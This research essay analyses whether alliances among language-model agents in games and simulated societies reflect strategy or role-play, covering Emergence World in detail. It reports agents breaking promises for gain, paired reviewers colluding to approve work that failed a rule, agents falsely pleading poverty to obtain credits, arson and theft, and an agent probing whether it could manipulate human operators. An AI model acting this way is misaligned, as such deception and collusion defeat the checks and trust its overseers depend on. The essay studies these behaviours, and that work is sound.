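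In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) entered ten models in 22 games with fixed rules. Two of the games depend on alliances and on voting other players out. Success may not reflect close attention to payoffs, since GPT-5-mini, one of the two best models overall, accepted 81% of bargaining offers that gave it less than half. *Agent Island* (2026), which uses a game modelled on the television show Survivor, cautions that its stakes are low and that agents may behave differently when more is at risk.

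The clearest evidence that agents will break promises for gain comes from simpler games. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told agents which actions all the players, including themselves, had publicly announced, and then let them act in private. Because the payoffs were explicit, the researchers could calculate when an agent would gain by breaking its promise if everyone else kept theirs. In games with two options, agents took more than 70% of these opportunities. The agents' reasoning seldom mentioned that they were breaking a promise. However, the researchers had written the promises, and a model may be less likely to keep a promise it did not make.

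The agents in the promise game had no shared past, whereas those in Chen's study gave away most of their points after ten rounds together. A shared history may restrain agents from taking an easy gain, although the two studies also used different models and tasks. Running the promise game after ten rounds of generous or selfish play would test this.

Two experiments changed the situation around an alliance. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a tournament, and adding competition between groups raised cooperation, mainly within the groups. The competition made helping one's own side more valuable but also introduced an enemy, so the payoffs and the story changed together. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute among allies over Greenland. When Russia acted as a visible spoiler, 16.1% of the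 coalition's actions were escalations, compared with 22.2% without a visible spoiler, the opposite of the researchers' simple prediction. The simulation assigned no payoff to each partnership, so it is hard to say whether restraint was the better strategy or just the way such a crisis is usually written.

### Reversing which choice is best

A reversal changes the payoffs so that the formerly best choice becomes the worse one, but keeps the description the same. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, did this by swapping the penalties for "cooperate" and "defect" in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection now gave each player one year in prison, and mutual cooperation gave each three. When the prompt named the game, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo opened with "cooperate" in all 20 runs of every condition, with either set of penalties. In the reasoning Ong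 published from runs with the swapped penalties, both models recommended tit-for-tat, a famous strategy that starts by cooperating.

The same exchange had a large effect when the wording was neutral, with the actions called X and Y and prison years replaced by lost dollars. GPT-4o with a reasoning step went from choosing Y in 5% of runs to choosing it in all of them. These were small tests on old models. After the exchange, "cooperate" was the selfish choice, since it shortened a player's own sentence whatever the other did. The evidence for recall is that both models justified choosing it with a textbook strategy for the ordinary game.

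Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested newer models with a reversal that had no such swap of words. Six players start with 40 units each. Every round, for ten rounds, each player can add nothing, 2 units or 4 units to a common fund. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe wipes out all savings with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20, so a group that pays exactly enough leaves each member with 20. A group that pays nothing leaves each member with 40(1 − p) on average. The two are equal when

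40(1 − p) = 20, or p = 0.5

The group does better by paying nothing when the risk is below 50%, and by reaching the target when it is above 50%. Yet when six copies of one model played together, each copy paid about 20 units at every risk above zero for four of the five models. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%.

Four models paid even at zero risk, when the money protected nobody: about 21 units for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 18 for Qwen3 235B and 37 for Grok 4.20. Extreme caution might explain paying 20 units against a small risk of losing everything, but it cannot explain paying when there is no risk. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk and its usual share whenever there was any risk.

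Not knowing which choice would earn more does not fully explain the models' behavior. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked the models whether paying a fair share or paying nothing would earn more. Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their payments stayed almost the same.

The original prompt did not give the agents a goal. When the researchers stated that only the agent's own final cash mattered, average payments at zero risk fell to 0.3 units for Claude and 1.4 for Gemini, while Grok still paid about 37. With this goal, only Luna moved from low payments at 10% risk (7.7 units) to the fair share at 90% (20.1). An agent that ignores a reversal may be pursuing a goal the experimenter did not expect, so a payoff test should state the goal.

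The agents responded much more to one another than to the risk. Each model played beside five scripted partners that always paid the same amount. On four models, the partners' behaviour accounted for 69 to 92% of the variation in payments, while the risk, including its interaction with the partners, accounted for at most 5%. If a player had always chosen the best response, the risk would have accounted for half of the variation. The partners' strong influence fits Chen's finding that observed behaviour drives favouritism. More capable agents may adapt better, since the five models were the kind developers might use to run many agents at once, and two ran without a reasoning mode.

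For alliances, the corresponding reversal changes which partner brings the highest payoff. In the food table for Vera, Oskar and Petra, Vera and Petra get 4 units each as a pair, anyone alone gets 2, and a pair that includes Oskar gets 1 each. The experimenter can swap Petra and Oskar in the table without changing the personas, the winter or the wording. Vera and Oskar would then get 4 each, and Vera and Petra only 1 each. As in the worked example with agents A, B and C, both versions contain the same numbers. The coalition game of Guo and colleagues would allow a similar swap, because it calculates a team's value from its members' skills.

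The reversal should also be large enough to outweigh an agent's concern for its friends. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) models an agent's choices as if it were maximising

value = own payoff + θ × others' payoffs − (γ/2) × squared distance from others' actions

Here θ measures concern for others and γ measures the pull towards copying them. A high θ can keep an agent with a poorer partner, as the weight w did in the worked example. But it cannot explain the pair in the food table's exchange. If Vera stays with Petra, each gets 1, and if Vera leaves, Petra gets 2 on her own. Vera should therefore leave even if she values Petra's food as much as her own.

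Conformity could still explain the alliances, so the experimenter should run each version from a fresh start, before the agents have any group behaviour to copy. This matters because partnerships between agents can outlast the reward that created them. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) found that pairs stopped colluding only after they lost their memories or the underlying cause was gone. The prompt would state the food rule and tell each agent to secure as much food as possible, and the experimenter would ask separate copies of the agents which pair earns most. If Vera and Petra pair up from the first day for 1 unit each, and the copies correctly answer that either would get 2 alone, then Vera and Petra cannot be pairing up for the food.

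## Running the same society again

If Vera and Petra pair up for 1 unit each in a single run of the village, it may be by chance, perhaps because the model happened to produce a friendly remark on the first day. An experimenter can rerun the village in three ways to answer different questions.

Repeating the village from the same start, with nothing changed, shows how much the outcome varies by chance. If the women pair up in nine runs out of ten, the pairing is probably more than an accident. To test a cause, the experimenter can branch the run by saving the village on day 20, restarting several copies from that day and changing one thing in some of them, such as the food rule. In a swap, the experimenter gives Vera's persona or her memories to another agent, to find out whether her loyalties come from the persona or the memories. Scripted rounds after a real history, like Chen's, resemble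 branches, except that the experimenter also writes what the other agents do. The PIMMUR audit's reruns were not repeats in this sense, because they corrected several faults in a published design.

The difficulty in rerunning a society comes after the restart. Saving the society is fairly easy, because an agent's state consists only of its persona, memories, recent conversation and settings. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a simulator that saves this state after every round and can start a new run from any saved round. The simulator in *SocioVerse2* (2026) instead replays the recorded actions up to the moment of the change, without calling the model, and then lets the model decide again.

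### Why the same start leads to different histories

A language model gives every possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. The lower it is, the more often the software picks the highest-scoring token, and at zero it always does. A run at zero should therefore be exactly repeatable.

Running the same society again often gives a different result with a hosted model, which a company runs on its own servers for many customers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. If two tokens have almost equal scores, rounding can change which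 one scores higher, so an agent's reply may depend on how busy the server is. Fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed controls only the random draw of tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows the effect with GPT-4.1, whose probabilities fluctuated over two weeks of requests containing only the letter "x". Even a request that runs alone can get a different answer when the server reuses stored work from an earlier request, according to *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026).

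Providers could fix the order of the additions, but this slows the server. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed exact repeatability cut the output of its whole batch by 56%.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that a provider may also replace a model without changing its name. OpenAI supplies a "fingerprint" code that helps users notice such changes, but Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, reviewed 28 published simulations and could not determine the code for any of them. Missing version details can make a comparison unreliable. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, compared agents that had talked with agents that had not. For DeepSeek, one of their six models, the two groups ran under different model names and nobody recorded the exact versions, so any difference between those groups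 could come from the model rather than from the conversation.

In a society, such small changes spread, and the histories diverge. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, measured this divergence in Werewolf, a party game in which two of the seven players secretly belong to a hostile team. They saved 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the days. With nothing changed, 14.2% of the votes differed from the originals. When they rewrote one player's speeches in simpler language with the same content, about 16% differed. The two-point difference is well within chance, but without the unchanged replays, an experimenter might have attributed the full 16% to the wording.

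Exact replay is therefore unrealistic on most hosted models. Researchers can still support a causal claim by running enough copies of the society with and without the change to compare how often each outcome occurs.

### How many runs a claim needs

The sample size is the number of runs, not the number of agents. Zheng and colleagues tested how conversation affects agents, using groups of eight copies of one model that differed only in a private briefing. After 30 rounds of discussing a budget, the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted about 0.9 points more, summed over five traits, than those of copies that never talked. Copies that wrote alone for the same number of calls showed about three quarters of this extra shift, so much of it may come from accumulating text rather than from interacting with other agents.

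With very few runs, even a complete separation between changed and unchanged runs could plausibly be due to chance. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. If the change has no effect, the probability that all three changed runs score higher than all three unchanged runs, or all score lower, is 2/20, or 10%. With four runs of each kind, the probability falls to 2/70, or about 3%.

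For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a standard formula gives the number of runs per version that has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose Vera and Petra pair up in half of the unchanged runs.

| Share of changed runs in which they pair up | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 90% | 17 |
| 80% | 36 |
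| 70% | 91 |
| 60% | 385 |

Downes and colleagues ran into these limits when they rebuilt the naming game of Flint Ashery and colleagues on a newer model. Their basic version settled on the letter M in 7 of 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate between 18 and 57%. Six variants that changed details such as the memory layout gave rates from 30 to 55%, all too close to the basic version's rate to distinguish with 20 runs. The original prompt asks the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer. In another variant, the prompt made the model the player, and all 20 runs settled on M, about three times as fast.

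Matched comparisons yield more information per run. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* pairs every changed run with an unchanged one that uses the same model and wording, then averages the differences. In a public goods game with five candidate rules, eight pairs were always enough to identify the rule with the strongest effect. Conclusions about all the rules were less stable, and those drawn from 40 pairs matched those from the full sample of 268 only 80.4% of the time.

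Researchers are starting to repeat simulations of whole societies. For example, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated technology forum 30 times. But in 37% of the simulations that Downes and colleagues reviewed, the number of runs was unclear.

### Fifty agents, ten times

Alisch and colleagues conducted the fullest study of repeated runs. Their 50 agents have fixed personas, write their own memories, and communicate through a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. The harness wakes an agent when it has a notification or has been idle for 30 minutes, and the agent can then read, reply, post, save a memory or stop. The agents have no task and no points to earn. The researchers ran an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, on their own hardware and fixed its weights and software, so no provider could update it between runs. They did not fix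 random seeds, so the ten worlds began with identical personas, memories and schedules and differed only through the random choice of words and its effect on timing.

Two agents are in contact during an hour if one messages, mentions or reads the other, and they become a lasting pair after seven such hours in a row. Nearly everyone was in contact at first. From one hour to the next, 57% of newer contacts ended, and only 1.4% of pairs that were out of contact resumed it. Lasting pairs had an 81% chance of still being in contact an hour later. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs in a world became lasting ones.

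The researchers used two baselines to find out whether the same pairs formed repeatedly. The simpler one gives every pair the same 6.6% chance of forming in each world. But sociable agents have more partners, so two of them will often pair up without any special preference for each other. The stricter baseline therefore keeps each agent's number of partners in each world and shuffles who the partners are.

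| Pairs that formed in at least | Observed | Expected if all pairs are equally likely | Expected from sociability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 worlds | 174 | 167.9 | 188.8 |
| 3 worlds | 56 | 29.5 | 53.3 |
| 4 worlds | 23 | 3.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 worlds | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

The number of lasting pairs that formed in four or more worlds is 1.9 times what sociability predicts. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, but the excess is only about 11 pairs. The counts also imply that 370 pairs formed in exactly one world, nearly half of all the lasting pairs across the ten. A single run would show that lasting pairs form, but would not reliably show which ones.

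The distance between two agents' questionnaire results did not predict whether they would form a lasting pair, and the similarity of their persona texts predicted it only very weakly. Their messages from the first two hours of contact were a better predictor. The researchers fed each message to a separate language model and used its internal activity to measure how strongly the text expressed various emotions and traits. Pairs whose early messages were alike and unusually intense became lasting at 1.24 times the normal rate when judged by emotions and 1.30 times when judged by traits. For some mismatched pairs, the rate was only 0.69 times normal by emotions and 0.59 times by traits.

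This could mean that a warm opening makes a friendship the likely continuation, as the role-play account holds. But agents that write to each other a lot at the start may simply go on doing so. The researchers found some support for this second explanation when they tried to predict the lasting pairs in a world they had held back, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Early expression scored 0.65, while activity before and during first contact scored 0.75. Adding everything else raised this only to 0.76.

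The result is also weak evidence about factions. A lasting pair has only two members, and reading counts as contact, so two agents who quarrel for seven hours qualify just as two friends would. The data don't show any agent favouring its partner over an outsider to its own disadvantage.

Recurrence has appeared in only one configuration. In ten worlds with the same personas on Llama 4 Scout, 11 pairs formed in three or more worlds, fewer than the 21.4 expected from sociability alone, and none formed in four. Three other sets of personas showed no excess either, but the researchers ran only five worlds with each, and random samples of five from the original ten worlds usually fail to show the effect too. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, agents kept up contact with an average of 39 of 49 possible partners, so there was hardly any selectivity to study.

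### Swapping personas and memories

For the swaps, Alisch and colleagues added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to a separate world. They then gave its memories to twenty ordinary agents, who kept their own personas, and gave its persona to agents that kept ordinary memories. Copies of the agents completed 40 tasks outside the running world. On a scale from 0 for the average ordinary agent to 1 for the most extreme authoritarian result, agents with the authoritarian agent's memories scored 0.60 and those with its persona scored 0.57. All twenty comparisons used the same authoritarian agent, and a less extreme one's memories might have a weaker effect.

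Another swap in the same world came closer to showing whom an agent sides with, which task results don't show. Leonard and Jacquelynn each had a lasting partner. The researchers exchanged their memories and conversation histories, kept their personas in place, and ran the world for another 24 hours. With Leonard's memories, Jacquelynn sent 1,148 messages to particular agents, compared with 53 when the world continued without the swap. Of the 1,148, 37% went to Leonard's former partners and 10% to her own, who had received all 53 without the swap. The researchers did not alter Leonard's partner, Mary Taylor. She sent Leonard 574 messages without the swap but none after it, when she began writing to Jacquelynn instead.

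The attachment moved with the memories, not the persona. But this was only one swap, and Leonard's former partners were also among the busiest public posters, so Jacquelynn may partly have been drawn to whoever was most active. The swap also doesn't show why the attachment existed, since Vera's memories of Oskar, for example, would contain both the story of their feud and a record of how useful he had been to her.

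### What recurrence can show

If Vera denounces Oskar in all ten runs of the town, chance is a poor explanation, but role-play and strategy could each still explain it. Every run repeats both the rivalry set up by her persona and the incentive offered by the mayor's office.

An alliance that fails to recur doesn't rule out either strategy or role-play. Strategic agents in a game with two equilibria can settle on one in some runs and the other in the rest. And if an opening prompt fits many characters, as Shanahan and colleagues argue, role-playing agents could act out a different story each time the same town is run.

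The fifty-agent worlds had no written payoffs, so the recurring pairs are hard to attribute to payoffs unless the agents valued something like getting replies. Certain personas may instead suit each other in ways the questionnaires missed, the model may have habits that particular personas trigger, or the identical schedules may have brought the same agents together early. Running the world a hundred times would give a more precise count of the pairs, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right. That requires changing only the story or only the incentive.

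### Changing one thing

Some recent tools trace an outcome back to individual actions. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples one step of a failed task from the same model and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides responsibility for events in simulated economies among the agents' actions using Shapley values, which average each action's contribution over every order in which the actions could be added. Such tools might identify Vera's first accusation as the act that started the town's feud, but they would not show whether she made it for the office or because the plot called for it.

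*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* changes a possible motive instead. One of its worlds is a street of 32 homes in mid-century America, where families decide whether to move. In one version, every family's persona includes a sentence stating a preference for living mostly among its own kind. Compared with matched runs without that sentence, the share of white families leaving in each half-year rose from 5.8% to 8.7%, while the share of Black families leaving rose only from 3.4% to 3.8%. Yet the street began 30% Black, so at the start only the Black families were not living mostly among their own kind. If families had acted only on the stated preference, the Black families should have been the first to leave.

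The pattern looks much more like the familiar history of white flight, which favours the role-play explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because each departure changed who lived on the street, and white families could have become the minority later. The setting may also have implied that Black families had fewer places to go.

Cahyono's design is the best for studying alliances that already exist. Pairs of agents checked each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, and a reward gave them an incentive to approve the work anyway. For each of three models, Cahyono saved 15 histories at the second episode in which both agents had approved, then resumed every history under each condition. The table shows how often both agents kept approving.

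| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memories | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No pair colluded without a payoff, so the payoff was necessary to start the collusion. Once collusion had formed, removing the payoff made little difference for two of the models. An experimenter who branched only after collusion had formed would have concluded that these agents ignore incentives.

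Cahyono also replaced one member of each pair with a fresh agent after the reward stopped. The newcomers never approved, but the remaining agents still approved in 56 to 99% of their verdicts, depending on the model. A further control showed that they were not just repeating themselves, since agents with a record of mostly refusing switched to approving almost at once when a new rule allowed it.

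The design covers only pairs on one kind of task, and only those that began colluding fairly quickly. Cahyono also tried it on simulated markets, but fresh agents there did not compete, so continued high prices would have proved nothing. For the same reason, a branching experiment on factions needs a setting where new agents don't take sides from the start.

In the village, the experimenter could start 40 runs and save each one twice, once before anyone has paired up and once after Vera and Petra have. From each saved point, one copy would continue unchanged. In a second, the experimenter would swap Petra's and Oskar's places in the food table and announce the new rule. In a third, the experimenter would keep the food table but change the story in both the memories and the personas. If, under the new food table, Vera chose Oskar in the early copies but stayed with Petra in the late ones,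 that would show that the pair formed because of food and lasted because of their shared history.

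## Alliances in Emergence World

Emergence World is an open-ended society whose alliances made the news in May 2026. Its makers did not save branches or change rewards, so any explanation of those alliances has to be based on the prompts, outcomes and logs.

Emergence AI, a New York company that develops autonomous agents for businesses, built the town. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku et al., 2026) describes five copies that ran in parallel for 15 days, each with ten agents. Four copies used a single model for all ten agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini). The fifth, the mixed world, had two agents on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. All five copies had the same roles, rules, map and starting resources.

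### What the prompt tells an agent

Each agent starts with three credits and constantly loses energy. Recharging takes credits, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents earn credits by presenting recent work at regular contests, where the others vote on who should get the grant. They can also give credits away or steal them, and one theft takes all the victim's credits, up to ten. Euronews (2026) reports that agents can also be killed by a vote at a council meeting. At these meetings, agents can also vote to pass laws and redistribute credits, and a proposal needs the support of 70% of the agents.

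The agents have more than 120 tools across more than 40 places. With one tool, an agent can give another agent one of 20 labels, including collaborator, best friend, rival and romantic partner. The harness then lists these relations in the agent's later prompts under headings such as "Close Bonds" and "Tensions", with a level of trust and a reason. A label chosen on the first day can therefore shape behaviour on the tenth, as it did in the imagined feud between Vera and Oskar.

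The prompt also suggests much of the drama, since it instructs agents to embrace their roles and show strong feelings by hugging, kissing or flirting. Flora, the resource strategist, is told to use her credits "to build loyalty or destabilize rivals" and to lobby agents before votes. Anchor, the conflict mediator, is told to "manufacture productive conflict". Every agent has a need called Influence, which it can restore with accepted proposals and good blog posts, but also by punching, threatening, kissing or hugging someone, though the same passage states that violence is criminal. This is heavy steering by the PIMMUR audit's standard of minimal control, so lobbying, romance and fights are unsurprising.

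### Five towns, five outcomes

The crime totals below come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's summary for general readers, and the rest come from Akkil and colleagues. "Declared relations" is the share of the 90 possible one-way links that agents labelled at least once.

| World | Survivors | Crimes | Declared relations | Labels used (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 36% | 5 |
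| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 48% | 9 |
| Grok | 0, after about four days | 183 | – | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within seven days | 2 | 1% | 1 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 38% | 12 |

All ten GPT-5-mini agents died because they neglected the actions that would have kept them alive. Survival was the clearest reward in the town, and since these agents didn't pursue it, it is risky to assume that the others made friends in order to survive.

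The Claude world looks like one large coalition. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, which Emergence AI calls a rubber-stamp dynamic. The voting rule probably makes the agents look more united than they were. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had backed it, and proposals received slightly fewer than six votes each on average. Agents who would have objected may often have arrived after the vote was over.

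Akkil and colleagues list coalition formation among the dynamics their platform should reveal, but none of their eleven indicators measures it. The relation counts measure how many links agents declared and how varied the labels were, but not whether any group favoured its own members.

### Mira and Flora

The best-known alliance was between two Gemini agents in the mixed world, Flora and the behaviour analyst Mira. According to the news site ForkLog, they became romantic partners, grew disillusioned with the town's government and began burning its buildings. Akkil and colleagues trace Flora's fires from three buildings on day 4 to twelve on day 12. By day 10 she had burned the library and the home of Kade, one of the two Claude agents, twice each.

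Emergence AI reports that Mira cast the deciding vote for her own removal after the government and the relationship had both broken down. In her diary, she called this "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". According to Verdict, the company described it as the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to end itself. In *The World that deleted itself*, the commentator reamby complains that press coverage treated the vote as spectacle, and considers the experiment's own framing poorly suited to interpreting it.

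Mira and Flora committed 216 of the 237 violations that Akkil and colleagues attribute to individual agents in the mixed world. But the company's summary lists 352 crimes in that world, and if other agents committed all the additional ones, the pair's share would fall from 91% to 61%. The paper also attributes 28 fires to Flora in one place and 56 in another. The detailed count lists 55 fires for all the agents together, so 56 may be the total for the whole town.

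It is also uncertain whether Mira and Flora were a faction. The published counts list offenders but not victims, so they don't show whether the two agents spared each other, shared credits or voted together. Two arsonists working separately would produce the same numbers. Akkil and colleagues have released the logs, so anyone could compare how Mira treated Flora with how she treated the other eight.

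If the pair were working together on the crimes, they earned little money from them. The detailed count lists 20 thefts, 53 fires and 143 punches or threats among the 216 crimes, and only the thefts yielded credits. Punches and threats restored Influence, so they may have been strategic, but hugs and flirting also restored it and were legal. The fires restored nothing listed in the prompt, and a burning building stays closed to everyone, including the arsonist, for four hours. A strategist might still burn the town hall to stop a vote or burn a rival's home to intimidate them. A full list of the burned buildings and the votes pending at the time would help test this.

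The arson tool's description tells the model to use it only if "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model that follows this has to consider what its character feels, and two disillusioned lovers are plausible arsonists. The romance is harder to classify as role-play or strategy. Lovers who turn against a failing state are a familiar plot, the menu offered the label, and the prompt recommended kissing. But each kiss also replenished a need, so it could have been strategic.

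Mira's last vote is difficult to explain by payoffs, since the ultimate goal in the prompt is to "live, explore, thrive, excel, evolve and find fulfillment". It is easier to explain as a tragic ending to her story. But the prompt also includes an instruction to do what agents believe is best for the community, and a character who valued integrity above survival could have reached the same decision by weighing the two. Her diary can't settle this, because it contains only her stated reasons. The company also emphasises Mira's attempts to test whether her billboard posts could manipulate the human operators, behaviour that it says nobody programmed. But her role description includes instructions to run social experiments and influence behaviour, so she had only applied them to a new audience.

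### Kade's revenge

On day 10 Kade threatened Flora ("You burned my home twice") and then stole from her twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions, and the same character committed none in the Claude world. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, in which an agent takes on the norms of those around it. Emergence AI goes further and suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers.

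Norm conformity explains this episode poorly. An agent copying the town's arsonists should have set fires or attacked bystanders, but Kade set no fires and aimed all three acts at the agent who had wronged it. Retaliation is a better explanation, but it is equally consistent with strategy and role-play, as were the thefts between being11 and being14 in TerraLingua.

The makers have stronger evidence for conformity, although they have given no figures. In Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), Akkil says that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. This would be evidence of copying rather than repayment, because the agent hugs third parties. The pattern could also arise if agents gathered for some reason that made them all affectionate or angry.

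Kade also had an ally in Lovely, the other Claude agent. Lovely built on Kade's earlier work in a published statistical study of the town, and placed 47 bricks in a monument to agents who had died. Both notable pairs in the mixed world therefore shared a model, although only 8 of the 45 possible pairs did. The prompt tells each agent which model powers its "brain", and in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, similar labels were enough to split agents into camps. Two pairs that observers chose because they were interesting are too few to show that the labels had this effect here, but it would be easy to test by deleting that line from the prompt.

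### Pleading poverty with money in hand

The best evidence for strategy comes from an audit of the agents' deception. Akkil and colleagues had a language model read all 70,489 logged actions and flag possible deception, then checked the flags against the town's records. In the mixed world they confirmed only 12 of 28 flags, partly because the model had mistaken true accusations of theft and arson for fabrications.

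In the most common confirmed lie, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent one, when the ledger showed that it had credits to spend. The audit confirmed 18 such statements in the Claude world, the most of any world, although that world had no crimes. It confirmed 7 in the mixed world, 4 in the Grok world and 3 in the Gemini world. The strategic account predicts this sort of behaviour, because agents need credits to stay alive and sending a message takes little effort.

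There were fewer schemes than flags, because a plea sent to five neighbours counts as five flags. The 29 flags in the Claude world came from about six episodes. Two of these were experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react, and they accounted for 11 flags. The other 18 came from perhaps four episodes of begging.

The audit also doesn't report whether the pleas brought in any credits. Agents could see a rough credit bracket for each of their neighbours, so even a careful liar ran some risk of exposure. One of the clearest cases makes little sense as strategy. In the Grok world, Mira announced that she was dying with 0% energy and asked for one credit while she held about 15, and she never recharged. Her behaviour fits an agent playing a beggar better than one that wanted to live, which would have spent the credits.

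A strategic faction should deceive outsiders and tell its own members the truth. The audit doesn't sort the lies by the relation between speaker and listener, so the lies provide little evidence about alliances. The relation labels in the logs would make that sorting possible.

### Offers without trades

Agents talked about corruption much more than they practised it. In the Grok world, they made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. Akkil and colleagues could verify only two vote trades across all five worlds, and no completed bribe. In one trade, Flora and Genome, both on Grok, voted for each other's proposals without payment. In the other, an agent in the mixed world received credits for its vote, but publicly refused the deal ("the Signal is not for sale") and returned the credits.

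That gap favours the role-play explanation, since a political drama calls for such offers whether or not anyone pays. Flora's role told her to lobby before votes, so some of the offers may simply have followed that instruction. But the offers could also be strategic, because an agent that promises payment, gets the vote and keeps its money comes out ahead. Agents in Shi and colleagues' promise game took most opportunities to gain by breaking a promise. In some of the failed deals the payment never arrived, which fits the strategic explanation, but in others the target voted the other way, which doesn't. The Grok agents also had only about four days and a handful of proposals in which to complete a deal, and Akkil and colleagues ran Grok without its reasoning mode, which may have made it worse at following a plan through.

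The exchange between Flora and Genome is the only confirmed coalition in the game-theory sense, because each gained a vote by giving one. It was a single trade that didn't require loyalty.

Shared fictions are the other main evidence for role-play. Akkil and colleagues describe the Gemini world as one of "shared hallucination", in which agents kept up stories that had no basis in the state of the world. Some agents claimed to have rewritten the credit ledger, which no tool allows. The researchers chose the label themselves from a coarse set of categories, and did not count how many alliances were based on such stories. A false claim to control the ledger could also be a bluff to frighten rivals.

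The survivors in the mixed world spent several days preparing for a new agent called Lux, which never existed. They passed a welcome protocol, and Kade and Lovely published a letter entitled "Your Arrival Changes Everything". It is hard to assign blame for this fiction, because the agents had voted to create Lux and the Town Hall Administrator, a language model built into the software, had marked the proposal as implemented. The agents therefore had reason to expect Lux. With only three of them left, they also had practical reasons to want a fourth, so preparing a welcome could have been sensible planning based on false information.

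### The same role on different models

Akkil and colleagues argue that violations depend on the model, not the role. Kade, the risk researcher, committed violations in 0.07% of actions when Claude ran the character and in 3.6% when Grok did. Under the same rules, total crimes ranged from zero in the Claude world to 683 in the Gemini world. Both differences seem to reflect trained dispositions.

However, Kade's two figures come from different worlds as well as different models. The Claude figure comes from the mixed world, and the Grok figure comes from a town full of Grok agents who attacked one another from the first day. Grok agents had a violation rate of 4.6% in that town and 0.4% in the mixed world. If Grok had run Kade in the mixed world, Kade's violation rate might have been much closer to the rate under Claude.

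Akkil and colleagues attribute the fall in Grok's rate to the restraining influence of a low-violation majority, but elsewhere they describe the mixed world as having a high-violation majority. Eight of the ten agents in that world committed few violations and the other two committed hundreds, so the right description depends on which agents the Grok agents were watching. The Grok agents also filled only three of the ten roles in the mixed world, and the fall could partly reflect which roles those were.

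Agents on the same model also differed widely. In the mixed world, Gemini ran three agents, whose violation rates were 7.8% for Flora, 3.1% for Mira and 0.6% for Anchor. Anchor had the lowest rate even though its role is the only one of the three that recommends physical confrontation, so the roles don't explain the order either. Judging by that rate, Anchor took only about 500 actions, roughly a third of Flora's total, and may have died before the worst of the conflict.

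Honesty also doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of a model. Claude agents told none of the confirmed lies in the mixed world, but they told the most lies about money in their own world. A disposition that depends so strongly on the other agents present can't predict much by itself. It may still be part of the cause, for example if Gemini agents are quicker than Claude agents to set fires after a quarrel.

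### Runs that would decide it

Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration several times and say its general character was consistent, but they report numbers from only one representative run per world. Readers therefore can't tell whether Mira and Flora would pair up again in another run of the mixed world. The researchers caution against drawing causal conclusions, and they didn't run a world without roles or the relation menu, or one where credits were worth more or less.

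The second season doesn't fill these gaps. Journal du Net's *Satya Nitta (CEO d’Emergence AI)* (2026) reports that it began on 29 June with the same characters and roles, new models from Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral, and unexpected shocks. A sudden shortage of credits would change payoffs, but it would also create a disaster story for the agents to act out, as the famines in Sugarscape do.

Four sets of runs would separate the explanations much better. All would use the mixed world with live news, weather and internet access switched off, which the platform allows.

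| Set | What changes | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged repeats | Nothing | How often Mira and Flora become allies |
| Partner bonus | Which partner earns Flora more credits | Whether Flora's alliance follows the bonus |
| Plain text | Roles become harmless differences such as hobbies, and the relation menu and the arson tool's stage direction disappear | Whether the alliance disappears with the story |
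| Shuffled models | A new random assignment of models to roles in each run | Whether alliances and crimes follow the model, the role or neither |

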